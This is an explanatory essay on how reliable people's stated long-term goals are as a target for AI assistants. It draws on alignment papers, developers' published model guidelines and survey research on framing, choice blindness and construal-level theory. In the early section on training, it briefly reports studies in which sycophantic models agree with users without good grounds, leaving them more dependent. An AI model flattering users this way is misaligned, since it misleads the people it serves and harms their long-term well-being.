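# How reliable people's stated long-term goals are as a target for AI assistants

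## What it means for an assistant to put a person's declared goals first

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, act for their users by keeping calendars, sending emails and booking trips. Most requests are small, and a good assistant simply carries them out. But people also ask for help with relationships, hard decisions and plans that run over years, and then a request can conflict with a long-term goal the same person has stated. Whether the assistant should put the goal first is partly a question of values and partly one of fact, because doing so makes sense only if people are reasonably reliable when they say what they want in the long run.

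A *declared goal* is what a person says, when asked or unprompted, that she wants over years or over a whole life. A *momentary request* is what she asks an assistant to do now. Suppose a woman has told the assistant that manages her calendar that she wants to finish a novel by age forty, and she keeps her weekends for writing. One evening she asks it to clear those weekends so that she can take a climbing course. The request is harmless and ordinary, and she may have excellent reasons for it, but an assistant that remembers their earlier conversations cannot fully serve both the request and the goal.

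### The weighting rule

A weighted average is the simplest way to make the conflict exact. For each action open to it, the assistant estimates how well the action fits the declared goal and how well it fits the request, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The *goal weight*, w, is the share of influence that the goal gets when the two conflict:

score of an action = w × (fit with the goal) + (1 − w) × (fit with the request)

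The assistant then takes the action with the highest score. At w = 0 it ignores the novel and clears the weekends. At w = 1 it leaves the calendar alone and won't free her Saturdays unless she gives up the novel as a goal. Invented numbers make the values in between easier to understand.

| Action | Fit with the goal | Fit with the request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the writing weekends and book the course | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8w |
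| Leave the calendar as it is | 1 | 0 | w |
| Clear the weekends and move the writing to weekday mornings | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1w |

With these numbers, the assistant does exactly as she asks when w is below about 0.29 and refuses to change the calendar when w is above about 0.73. Between the two, it moves the writing to weekday mornings, which she did not ask for but might well accept. Without that compromise, the assistant switches from full compliance to refusal at a weight of about 0.56. An intermediate goal weight therefore leads to a compromise only if someone has thought of one.

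The weight matters only when the declared goal and the request conflict. If the climbing course met on Tuesday evenings, booking it would suit both the novel and the request, so the assistant would book it whatever the value of w.

### Who wants more weight on the long term

Today's assistants tend to favor the immediate request over the person's declared goals, largely because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Raters judge the answers on the spot, and nobody checks months later how the advice turned out.

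In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that rating answers one at a time works for code and summaries but goes wrong when people ask for guidance about their lives. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The soothing answer (the other person is probably busy) may be correct, and a rater would favour it every time. But over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single answers don't measure that harm. They also cite experiments by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow an assistant's personal advice without their well-being improving, and by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic models, which agree with users without good grounds, make users more dependent and less inclined to act for the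 good of others.

They would let providers keep the ordinary assistant as it is, but want them to offer at least one widely accessible mode that is trained and tested to support users' long-term well-being. Users would choose this mode themselves and pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does the job, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges her. When the assistant pushes back, it gives a short reason, and she can still overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. As a concierge, the novelist's assistant would clear the weekends. As a coach, it would first bring up the novel and ask how the two plans fit together, then clear the weekends if she insisted.

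Anderson and colleagues address the objection that their approach is paternalistic because any idea of well-being carries contested values and a coach's pushback can turn into pressure. They answer with choice, reversibility and openness about reasons. They concede that defaults, labels and the framing of the interface can steer people even in a mode they have chosen, so they want those audited too. They are less convincing on measurement. Some critics think long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on, and Anderson and colleagues reply that the present alternative is engagement and retention, which nobody audits. That criticism of engagement is fair, but it does not make a follow-up questionnaire accurate. They also propose a design without reporting a trial of the mode itself.

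*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They group those consequences into cognitive capacity, social health, affective well-being, and identity and agency, and for each they compare a near-term benefit with a possible later harm. For cognitive capacity, they cite a year-long study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues of cancer specialists who worked with AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual decline in expertise. But rehearsing a difficult conversation with an assistant can raise a person's confidence in the real one, and companion programs seem to help people who already have a moderate circle of friends.

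Denton and colleagues caution that the way developers train a model is one influence among many, and that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to any particular behaviour of the model. They also draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms moved from counting clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but mostly measured that value as retention and continued use, which can go together with addiction. Optimising for the long term does little to protect users if the platform measures the wrong thing.

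### Stated goals or measured well-being

Both papers call for something other than a high goal weight, and this affects how much their proposals depend on what people say about themselves.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train on measured outcomes: less regret, progress toward the user's stated goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They propose collecting these through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. For studies, they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures flourishing. In their proposal, the assistant also cites the user's stated goals when it explains why it is pushing back. Denton and colleagues rely on measurement alone. They want researchers to turn long-term evidence, from sources such as diaries and repeated surveys, into training objectives. They also reject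 replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed conception of welfare, and ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon and by which values.

An assistant that put the declared goal first would defend the novelist's weekends because she said the novel mattered. An assistant trained on later well-being would favor the climbing course, whatever she had said about the novel, if users who dropped a solitary project for a sociable one tended to report less regret afterwards. The design that Anderson and colleagues propose could combine the two awkwardly, with the assistant pushing back because of a pattern in other people's regrets and then citing her novel as the reason.

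Counting progress toward goals as a good outcome takes the goals as given, so someone who makes rapid progress toward something she will turn out not to want still scores well. Therefore, although neither group proposes w = 1, errors in people's declared goals would still do damage in the mode that Anderson and colleagues describe, both in what counts as success and in the reasons the assistant gives.

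### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a long document on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists five things for Claude to attend to when someone gives it a task: immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and well-being. "Final goals" here means the motive behind the particular request, which is narrower than a person's declared goals. For example, a user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them.

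Askell and colleagues address life goals mainly under well-being, where they want Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. This can conflict with respecting her autonomy, which includes her right to decide matters within her own life. If Claude disagrees with how she wants a bug fixed, for example, it can voice the concern but should then try to fix it her way. They also warn against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

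Askell and colleagues describe a case in which a declared goal changes what Claude should do. They write that relying on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. Similarly, if a novelist tells Claude that she wants to become a better writer and later asks it to draft her third chapter, her earlier remark is a reason for Claude to check with her before writing it.

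OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a more formal procedure that ranks instructions by who gives them. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one overrides the earlier one. The novelist's messages all have the same rank because they come from a single user. Even if she had gone beyond stating a goal and told the assistant never to let her book anything over her writing weekends, her later request to clear them would override that instruction by default.

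When a user merely states a goal, OpenAI wants the assistant to treat it as context for working out what the user means, not as an instruction. The assistant should consider how to help users reach their long-term goals, but it should never pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not write to the colleague itself. It may politely push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It also must not go beyond the scope the user has agreed to because doing so seems good for the user. If a request seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask before taking any potentially costly step, such as paying a course fee.

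These provisions come from the text of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The changes it listed concern teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's limits, and do not affect the treatment of long-term goals, but it also made small edits that it did not describe. The document sets a target, which OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is usually up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave. OpenAI also commits there to optimising answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. This commitment does not settle the harder question of how to tell what benefits a user.

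Neither company gives a number for the goal weight, and outsiders can infer one only by testing what a model does when the declared goal conflicts with the user's request. Still, both sets of rules suggest that the goal has some influence over what the assistant says and very little over what it does once the user has made up her mind. A single w hides this difference, because an assistant that mentions the novel and then clears the weekends has a goal weight above zero in conversation and close to zero in action.

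### When a declared goal counts as wrong

Calling a goal report unreliable requires something to check it against. If the novelist says she wrote ninety pages last year, she can count them. She has no similar way to check "I want to finish a novel by forty", and people who call goals mistaken use at least three different standards.

One standard is *later feelings*, or how she feels once the book is done compared with how she would have felt if she hadn't written it. Another is *later endorsement*, or whether she looks back and approves of having made the novel her goal. The last is *later choice*, or whether she keeps protecting her writing time when she is free not to, and whether she starts a second book.

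The three standards can lead to different verdicts for the same person. She might finish the novel, feel flat within a month, remain proud of it for the rest of her life and never write another line. The goal was then a poor guide by her feelings but a good one by her later endorsement, and her choices don't clearly support either verdict. Each standard also has a weakness. Feelings leave out the other reasons people want things. Endorsement comes from a person who has been shaped by the pursuit she is judging and would rather not think the years were wasted. Choices reflect tiredness and temptation as well as values. Under every standard, she also sees only the life she led, so the novelist who skipped the climbing course never learns what it would have meant to her.

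Two studies that measure different things can disagree about reliability without either being wrong. Regret, which Anderson and colleagues want developers to track, is closest to later endorsement. The emotional states that Denton and colleagues classify as affective well-being count as later feelings.

### Random and systematic error

Whichever standard one picks, a report can miss it in two ways. Suppose the novelist rates how much finishing the book matters to her from 0 to 10, and that the right answer, by the chosen standard, is 6. Her report is then

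report = right value + systematic error + random error

*Random error* scatters her answers around the right value. On four days she might say 4, 8, 5 and 7. Any one of these answers could mislead an assistant, but their average is 6. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so averaging four answers halves it and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

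*Systematic error* pushes the answers in one direction. Now she says 8, 9, 8 and 9, which average 8.5. Asking her another hundred times will not bring the average down to 6, and will only make the assistant more confident of the wrong number. These answers are also more consistent than the scattered ones, so anyone who judged reliability by consistency would prefer them.

If the errors in a person's stated goals are random, an assistant can ask again on another day and in different words, and give the stated goals little weight until the answers settle. If the errors are systematic, the assistant needs to correct for them, which requires knowing their direction and rough size. Research usually provides both for the average person, but the assistant is helping one person who may not resemble the average. Errors can also be systematic within each person but random across people. If one person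 always overstates her ambitions and her neighbour always understates his by the same amount, a survey of the two would find no bias.

The distinction between random and shared errors in people's stated goals matters more for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users than for a human adviser. If the errors are random, the assistant will defend some people's goals too stubbornly and give up others too easily. Giving stated goals a high weight when people share a bias moves all of them in the same direction. Requests can also contain both kinds of error, including present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks.

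In the novelist's case, error can enter at five points between the question that prompts her to name a goal and the Saturday on which her assistant acts on it:

1. Someone asks what she wants from the coming years, and the wording, order or format of the question affects what she answers.
2. She names an outcome, a finished novel, and may not have counted what it costs in weekends, money and other things she enjoys.
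3. In wanting the outcome she relies on an affective forecast, a prediction of how reaching it will make her feel.
4. She also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the woman who turns forty will care about the same things as the woman who is speaking.
5. The assistant has to turn her sentence into an estimate of how much one lost weekend hurts the novel, and it can misjudge that even if she was right about everything else.

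## How the way a question is asked changes the goals people report

An assistant learns a person's goals by asking about them or picking them up in conversation, and either way it gets an answer to one particular question. If it asks the novelist what she wants from the next ten years and gives her an empty text box, she might write that she wants to finish her book. If it shows her a list of twelve ambitions, she might tick "staying close to my family", which is just as true but hadn't come to mind. This is a *framing effect*, in which wording, order or format changes an answer although the content of the question stays the same.

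### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering into five steps, and the form of the question can influence each of them. The first step is interpreting the question. Because the question comes from the program that runs her calendar, the novelist may assume that "what you want" means projects that take up time. The numbers on a scale also affect how people read it. In one survey, a representative sample rated their success in life higher on a scale from −5 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 10, presumably because people took −5 to mean outright failure but took 0 at the bottom of the other scale to mean only a lack of success.

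Next she searches her memory. Nobody goes through all their wishes before answering, so she is more likely to mention a goal she talked about yesterday than one she last thought about in spring. She forms a judgement from whatever has come to mind and gives it in the required format, which may be a sentence, a number or a tick. Finally, she may edit the answer for the listener. She might tell a friend that she wants to earn more than her sister, but not a company that will keep the answer on file.

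These steps are much the same whatever the topic. According to *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report from the National Academies Press, they matter for political attitudes, consumer preferences and well-being. Normal ageing can also change them profoundly, so the same question may influence a 25-year-old user and a 75-year-old user differently.

### Whether there is a goal to report

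A framing effect may occur because the novelist already has a goal and a badly worded question distorts her report of it. Or she may have no settled answer until someone asks, and then work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the second idea *preference construction*. Wu (2026) defends a strong version of it in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of people who rate AI answers, claiming that people construct their preferences while answering rather than retrieving stable ones from memory.

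Much of the classic evidence concerns gambles. From 1971 on, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet yet put a higher price on the riskier one, so their preference reversed depending on how they were asked. But few people have a view about such bets before an experiment, whereas the novelist may have thought about her book for years. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people are more likely to have ready answers to familiar questions they have had time to think about, and that otherwise they have to derive an answer from more basic values.

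Those basic values seem fairly stable. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) cite evidence that people's ranking of broad values, such as security, achievement and concern for others, usually changes only gradually over years. They also cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers shifted the values people reported, for example by asking them to give reasons for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, though one 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The novelist may therefore value creative work throughout her adult life and still have made up "a finished novel by forty" on the day someone asked her for a goal. An assistant that protects her weekends relies on that specific goal, which is more likely than her broad values to depend on the question.

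### Lists, ratings and rankings

Surveys about work and children provide the most direct evidence on what people say they want. American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group to say in their own words what they would most prefer in a job. Another group chose from five options: high income, security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Many people in the first group named things that were not on the list.

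The two researchers found a larger effect when they asked a representative sample what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was one of the options on a list, 61.5% chose it. When people had to answer in their own words, only 4.6% said anything similar. Neither figure is obviously the right one. A list can remind people of something they care about but forgot to mention, but it can also suggest a good-sounding answer they would never have thought of.

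Wording can also change which groups of people appear to differ. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that some kinds of wording choice affected how strongly answers were related to education, while others mainly changed the totals. They also found that combining several questions into an index did not adequately solve the problem, which is what one would expect if the questions share a bias.

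Answers to a fixed list can look very steady. *Changing Work Values in the United States, 1973–2006* (Kalleberg and Marsden, 2013) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to track how workers ranked the same five features of a job. Important work with a sense of accomplishment came first throughout the period, while income and security generally rose in relative priority. Kalleberg and Marsden suggest that this rise reflects growing economic insecurity, so the answers apparently also responded to real events. But workers could rank only the five features they were shown, so the survey could not record that someone mainly wanted pleasant colleagues.

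Researchers who give people a list must also choose whether to ask them to rate each item separately or put the items in order. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two methods using the 1980 General Social Survey, which asked which qualities people value in children. Ratings and rankings produced a similar order for the sample as a whole, but they differed in latent structure, meaning which values tend to go together in the same person. This is partly because anyone who moves obedience up a ranking has to move something else down, perhaps independence, which makes the two look opposed. Someone using ratings can rate both highly.

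Researchers disagree about whether ratings or rankings are better. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin returned to 466 people from the same survey to examine why the two methods produce different correlations. Critics of ratings often complain that many people give several values the same high score, which hides the order of their priorities. Rankings take more time and concentration, and the order of the list can affect them. When the 1984 General Social Survey varied the order of its list of children's qualities, people favoured those near the top, especially people with less cognitive sophistication. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (1996), Maio, Roese and colleagues claim that ratings are more valid.

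Rating and ranking agree on group averages, but that doesn't help an assistant much, because it has to serve one person. If the novelist rates her book, her health and her friendships each at 9 out of 10, the assistant learns nothing about what to do when they conflict. If she ranks the book first, the assistant learns the order but not how much more the book matters to her, which it also needs to know, at least roughly, to weight her goals.

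The best-known example of a question-order effect concerns life satisfaction, which is related to goals but not the same. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question did, which suggested that people judged their whole lives by whatever the previous question had brought to mind. But in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published findings in laboratories around the world, the correlation was about the same in both orders. The 1991 result is therefore weak evidence that people construct such judgements on the spot, and the open and closed questions provide better evidence.

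### Failing to notice a changed answer

People with firm access to their own preferences should notice when someone changes their answers. Petter Johansson and colleagues tested this by showing people photographs of two faces and asking which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

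In later experiments, researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. According to Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes as they happened, and some who didn't notice went on to defend the opposite of what they had said. Reversing political answers also shifted how people intended to vote, so an altered answer can influence what someone wants afterwards.

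Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task used to train AI assistants. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. After four of each person's comparisons, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. Some may have noticed without saying so, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.

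A preference between two unfamiliar replies is very weak, and the page did not show the two side by side. People noticed far more swaps when the answers concerned their moral and political views. The novelist would surely object if her assistant told her she had always wanted a different career. But she might well accept a smaller change, such as "publish a novel" in place of "finish a novel". That change would matter because publishing also involves agents, publicity and a lot of rejection.

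### When a chatbot asks the question or writes the summary

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes the values people report. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire on values. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

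Rahman and colleagues compared how much weight people gave to values concerned with their own interests and with other people. On a six-point scale, the conversations moved people towards their own interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the fixed text did, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change was a rise in *self-enhancement* (values such as achievement and power), while people's stated concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had practically disappeared.

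The effect was modest and brief, and the participants were advising someone else. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think might explain part of the effect. Still, an assistant that asks about long-term goals at the end of a conversation about careers may record a passing emphasis and keep it for years.

An assistant could infer a person's values from everyday chat instead of asking. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties talked to a chatbot for about a month. A model then filled in a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the conversations. On average, its scores matched the person's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. When participants compared charts of the two results without knowing which was which, 75% preferred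 the one based on their own answers.

The remaining quarter had some reason to prefer the model's version. One participant realised that she had misread several of the survey questions, and another thought she had picked middling answers out of habit. But the model also treated not mentioning a subject as not caring about it. One man had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. He agreed with the explanation. The model may have corrected him, or he may simply have deferred to a fluent account of himself, and we can't tell which from the exchange.

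Evidence from political writing suggests that asking users to approve a written summary of their goals is a weak safeguard. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from each writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

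Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-written rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. When writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better, which may sometimes have been true. But most writers also said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme. Warning them about this made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred it. The distortions were largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from. An assistant that expands "finish novel by 40" into a paragraph about the user's lifelong dream would have similarly little to work from.

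### Learning from people who answer consistently

Economists have a method for recovering some information about preferences when answers depend on the frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, begin with an invented company that asks customers whether it may use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. Each customer sees only one version, so nobody can tell directly who would have answered the same way in both. The method needs four assumptions:

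1. The frame does not change which option a person actually prefers.
2. Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would answer, as it is when the company assigns frames at random.
3. People who would choose the same option in both frames really do prefer it.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Under these assumptions, the 40% who agree when they have to opt in would also agree when they have to opt out. The 35% who refuse when they have to opt out would also refuse when they have to opt in. That makes 75% of customers consistent, and the remaining 25% follow whatever the default is. Among consistent customers, the share who want to give permission is

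share in favour = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

This 53% describes only the consistent customers. Among all customers, the share in favour is between 40% and 65%, depending on what the inconsistent quarter want. Fischhoff suggested that inconsistent people may have no relevant preference. If so, 53% is the share among everyone who has one. Otherwise, researchers need to estimate the missing preferences, which may well differ from those of the consistent customers. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

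The formulas depend heavily on the fourth assumption. If some customers do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, the formulas only show that the share of all customers in favour is between 5% and 100%.

The provider of an assistant could use the same method on goals by randomly giving half of its users one wording of a yes-or-no question about creative ambitions, for example, and the other half another wording. The provider could then estimate roughly how many users would give the same answer to either wording, but not which users they are. The first assumption is harder to defend for goals than for data sharing because, on the construction view, the wording may help create the goal. The third assumption fails whenever both wordings lead users to make the same mistake. For example, if users forget how many weekends it takes to write a novel, their "yes" is a poor guide even if they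 give it under both wordings.

### Showing people their own contradictions

An assistant that talks to the same user more than once could show her two conflicting answers and ask which she meant. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asking 596 Cornell University students about hypothetical retirement investments. Some questions described the same gamble in two ways, for instance as two 50% chances in a row and as a single 25% chance. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed them side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could change either answer, swap them or leave both alone.

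The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised inconsistent answers 46.0% of the time. As a check, the researchers also invited them to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent, and the students changed those only 1.9% of the time. By the end of the second session, the inconsistency rate had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases. Circular choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Average willingness to take risks did not change systematically, so the procedure seems mainly to have removed noise.

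Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have hinted that consistency was the right answer. The check shows that students did not change answers just because they were invited to, but when their answers were inconsistent, they could still have guessed what the researchers hoped for. An assistant that points out a contradiction in someone's goals gives the same hint, and a user who trusts it may change their goals in response.

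In a gamble, two 50% chances in a row amount to a 25% chance, so a student who treats them differently has good reason to think she made a mistake. No such rule requires the novelist to give the same answer when she describes her hopes in a sentence and when she ranks them on a list. Even with gambles, the students did not treat every difference as an error. Inconsistencies showed no sign of falling on one of the six principles the researchers tested, which concerned outcomes that could have happened but no longer can. Letting people reconsider can make their goals more coherent without establishing that they are the right ones.

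### What happens when an assistant stores one answer

When an assistant stores one answer and keeps using it, a framing effect becomes a lasting error. Suppose the novelist's assistant asks how important the book is from 0 to 10 and divides by ten to get the goal weight. After a conversation about her career she says 8, which gives a weight of 0.8. With the numbers in the calendar example, the assistant then refuses to clear her weekends. If it had asked after a conversation about her friends, she might have said 6. At a weight of 0.6, it would have moved the writing to weekday mornings, and she could have gone climbing.

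Repeating a question in the same words does little to correct for the effect of its wording, because the wording biases the answers in the same direction each time. Some wordings are meant to shift answers. For example, designers of recommender systems have tried asking people what they would "ideally" want.

The assistant can limit errors caused by how a question is asked by storing the question, the date and the user's exact words, and by asking again in a different format. A longer dialogue about the goal could help more, but the chatbot would also influence the user's answers. If the novelist puts the book first in a text box but fourth in a ranking, the assistant can reasonably give that goal less weight until she has worked out which answer she means. The two questions should come fairly close together. If the assistant asks one in March and the other in November, it can't tell whether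 her answer changed because of the wording or because she changed her mind.

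## Whether distant goals are stated without their costs

The novelist might put her book first, whether she answers in a text box, a rating or a ranking, without thinking about what she would have to give up to write it. Psychologists distinguish a goal's *desirability* (how good the outcome would be) from its *feasibility* (how hard it is to reach, or how much one must give up to reach it). For the novel, desirability is how good it would be to have finished the book, while feasibility involves several years of weekends, perhaps some lost income, and less time with friends. If people think mainly about desirability when a goal is years away, they will systematically state goals that they would want less if they considered what reaching them requires.

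The most influential argument that people state distant goals without their costs comes from *construal-level theory*, but the evidence for that theory now looks much weaker than it did ten years ago. Research on how people estimate time gives separate reasons to expect them to neglect costs.

### How distance could change what people weigh

The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed the theory in the late 1990s. *Construal level* means how abstractly a person thinks of something. At a high level she thinks of its purpose, and at a low level of its concrete steps. Writing a novel can be "telling the story I have always wanted to tell" or "getting up at six to fix chapter nine". The argument has four steps:

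1. An event lies further away in time.
2. People therefore think of it more abstractly, by its purpose and not by its steps.
3. Desirability belongs to the purpose and feasibility to the steps, so desirability gains weight and feasibility loses it.
4. People therefore choose attractive but difficult things for the distant future, and easier but less attractive things for next week.

Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), attribute the second step to habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and can often put off thinking about them until then. They get used to thinking of distant events in outline, and still do so even when they already know the details.

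Suppose the novelist rates the novel 9 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, and the climbing course 6 and 8. If desirability gets 80% of the weight, the novel scores 7.8 and the course 6.4. If it gets 40%, the novel scores 5.4 and the course 7.2. Her preference reverses once the weight on desirability falls below 62.5%, even though she has learned nothing new and her ratings haven't changed. On this account, her declared goal for her life at forty can conflict with her request about Saturday simply because the goal is more distant.

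### What the early experiments found

In the first of five studies reported in 1998, Liberman and Trope tested whether people think more abstractly about things further in the future. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions.

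In another study, students at Tel Aviv University chose real course assignments. The topics ranged from interesting ones, such as romantic love, to less interesting ones, such as the history of social psychology, and the reading was either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Each student chose one assignment to start at once and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. Students tended to choose easier but less interesting assignments to start at once, and more interesting but harder ones for later.

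In another study, students estimated how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, paid work and watching television. They planned 67.5 hours in total for the coming week and 81.5 hours for a week one year away. For the coming week, students who planned more academic work planned less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). For the distant week, the two were practically unrelated (0.09). Trope and Liberman conclude that people consider each distant activity on its own and forget that it takes time from the others. The missing trade-off is better evidence of a mistake than the higher total, since a person could fit 81.5 hours of activities into a week. For example, someone might plan to write a novel and take a climbing course next year without noticing that both need the same Saturdays.

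Later experiments extended the idea to risk and feedback. When people bid for gambles they would play that day, they offered most for a good chance of a small prize. For gambles two months away, they offered most for a small chance of a large prize, although the average payoffs were the same. People also preferred accurate but unflattering feedback about themselves in the distant future, and flattering but uninformative feedback in the near future. If this holds for AI assistants, someone may sign up to have an AI coach challenge her next year but ask for reassurance tonight.

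None of these experiments establishes which choice is the mistake. The student who picks the English reading on romantic love may be neglecting the effort it takes, or the one who picks the easy Hebrew reading may be giving too much weight to a week's inconvenience because of present bias. The results would explain why goals and requests differ, but they don't show that the request is the better guide.

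### A test in 78 laboratories

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) tested the second step of the argument on a far larger scale in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories collected usable answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of just under 22.

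The theory makes the same prediction for four kinds of distance, which are time, space, social distance and likelihood. Each participant took part in one of four experiments and was randomly assigned to imagine something near or something distant. The experiment on time repeated the 1998 study with the same 19 activities. The one on space repeated a 2006 study in which people imagined living in a new apartment, either near their own city or far away. There were no suitable studies to repeat for the other two, so the researchers adapted the same method. For social distance, people described the actions of someone very similar to or very different from themselves. For likelihood, they imagined helping a friend move house, with either a 95% or a 5% chance that the move would happen.

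In all four, the outcome was the number of abstract descriptions people chose. The researchers reported differences as *d*, the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For distance in time, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average when they imagined next year and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow:

d = (9.41 − 9.09) / 4.0 ≈ 0.08

The effect in the 1998 study was 0.92. At that size, a randomly chosen person who imagined next year would give more abstract answers than a randomly chosen person who imagined tomorrow about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, that falls to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

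| Kind of distance | Original d | New d | New d after allowing for how positive the options sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Social | none | −0.27 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and its 95% confidence interval (0.003 to 0.16) barely excluded zero. The effect was clear in five of the 19 activities and clearly reversed in another five.

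The social result seemed to contradict the theory, because people described someone similar to themselves more abstractly than someone dissimilar, but the questionnaire was probably responsible. Before data collection, a reviewer had pointed out that the abstract options might sound nicer, and about 600 other people did rate them as nicer. "Securing the house", for example, makes a person sound more purposeful than "putting a key in the lock". People apparently chose the more flattering description for someone like themselves. When the researchers controlled for this, the social effect disappeared and the effect of time grew slightly.

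### Why earlier experiments found so much more

Hundreds of published experiments had supported the theory. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) combined 267 of them, from 106 papers, in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*. They found that psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, and another on the judgements and choices that abstraction is supposed to change. They counted the greater weight on desirability among these.

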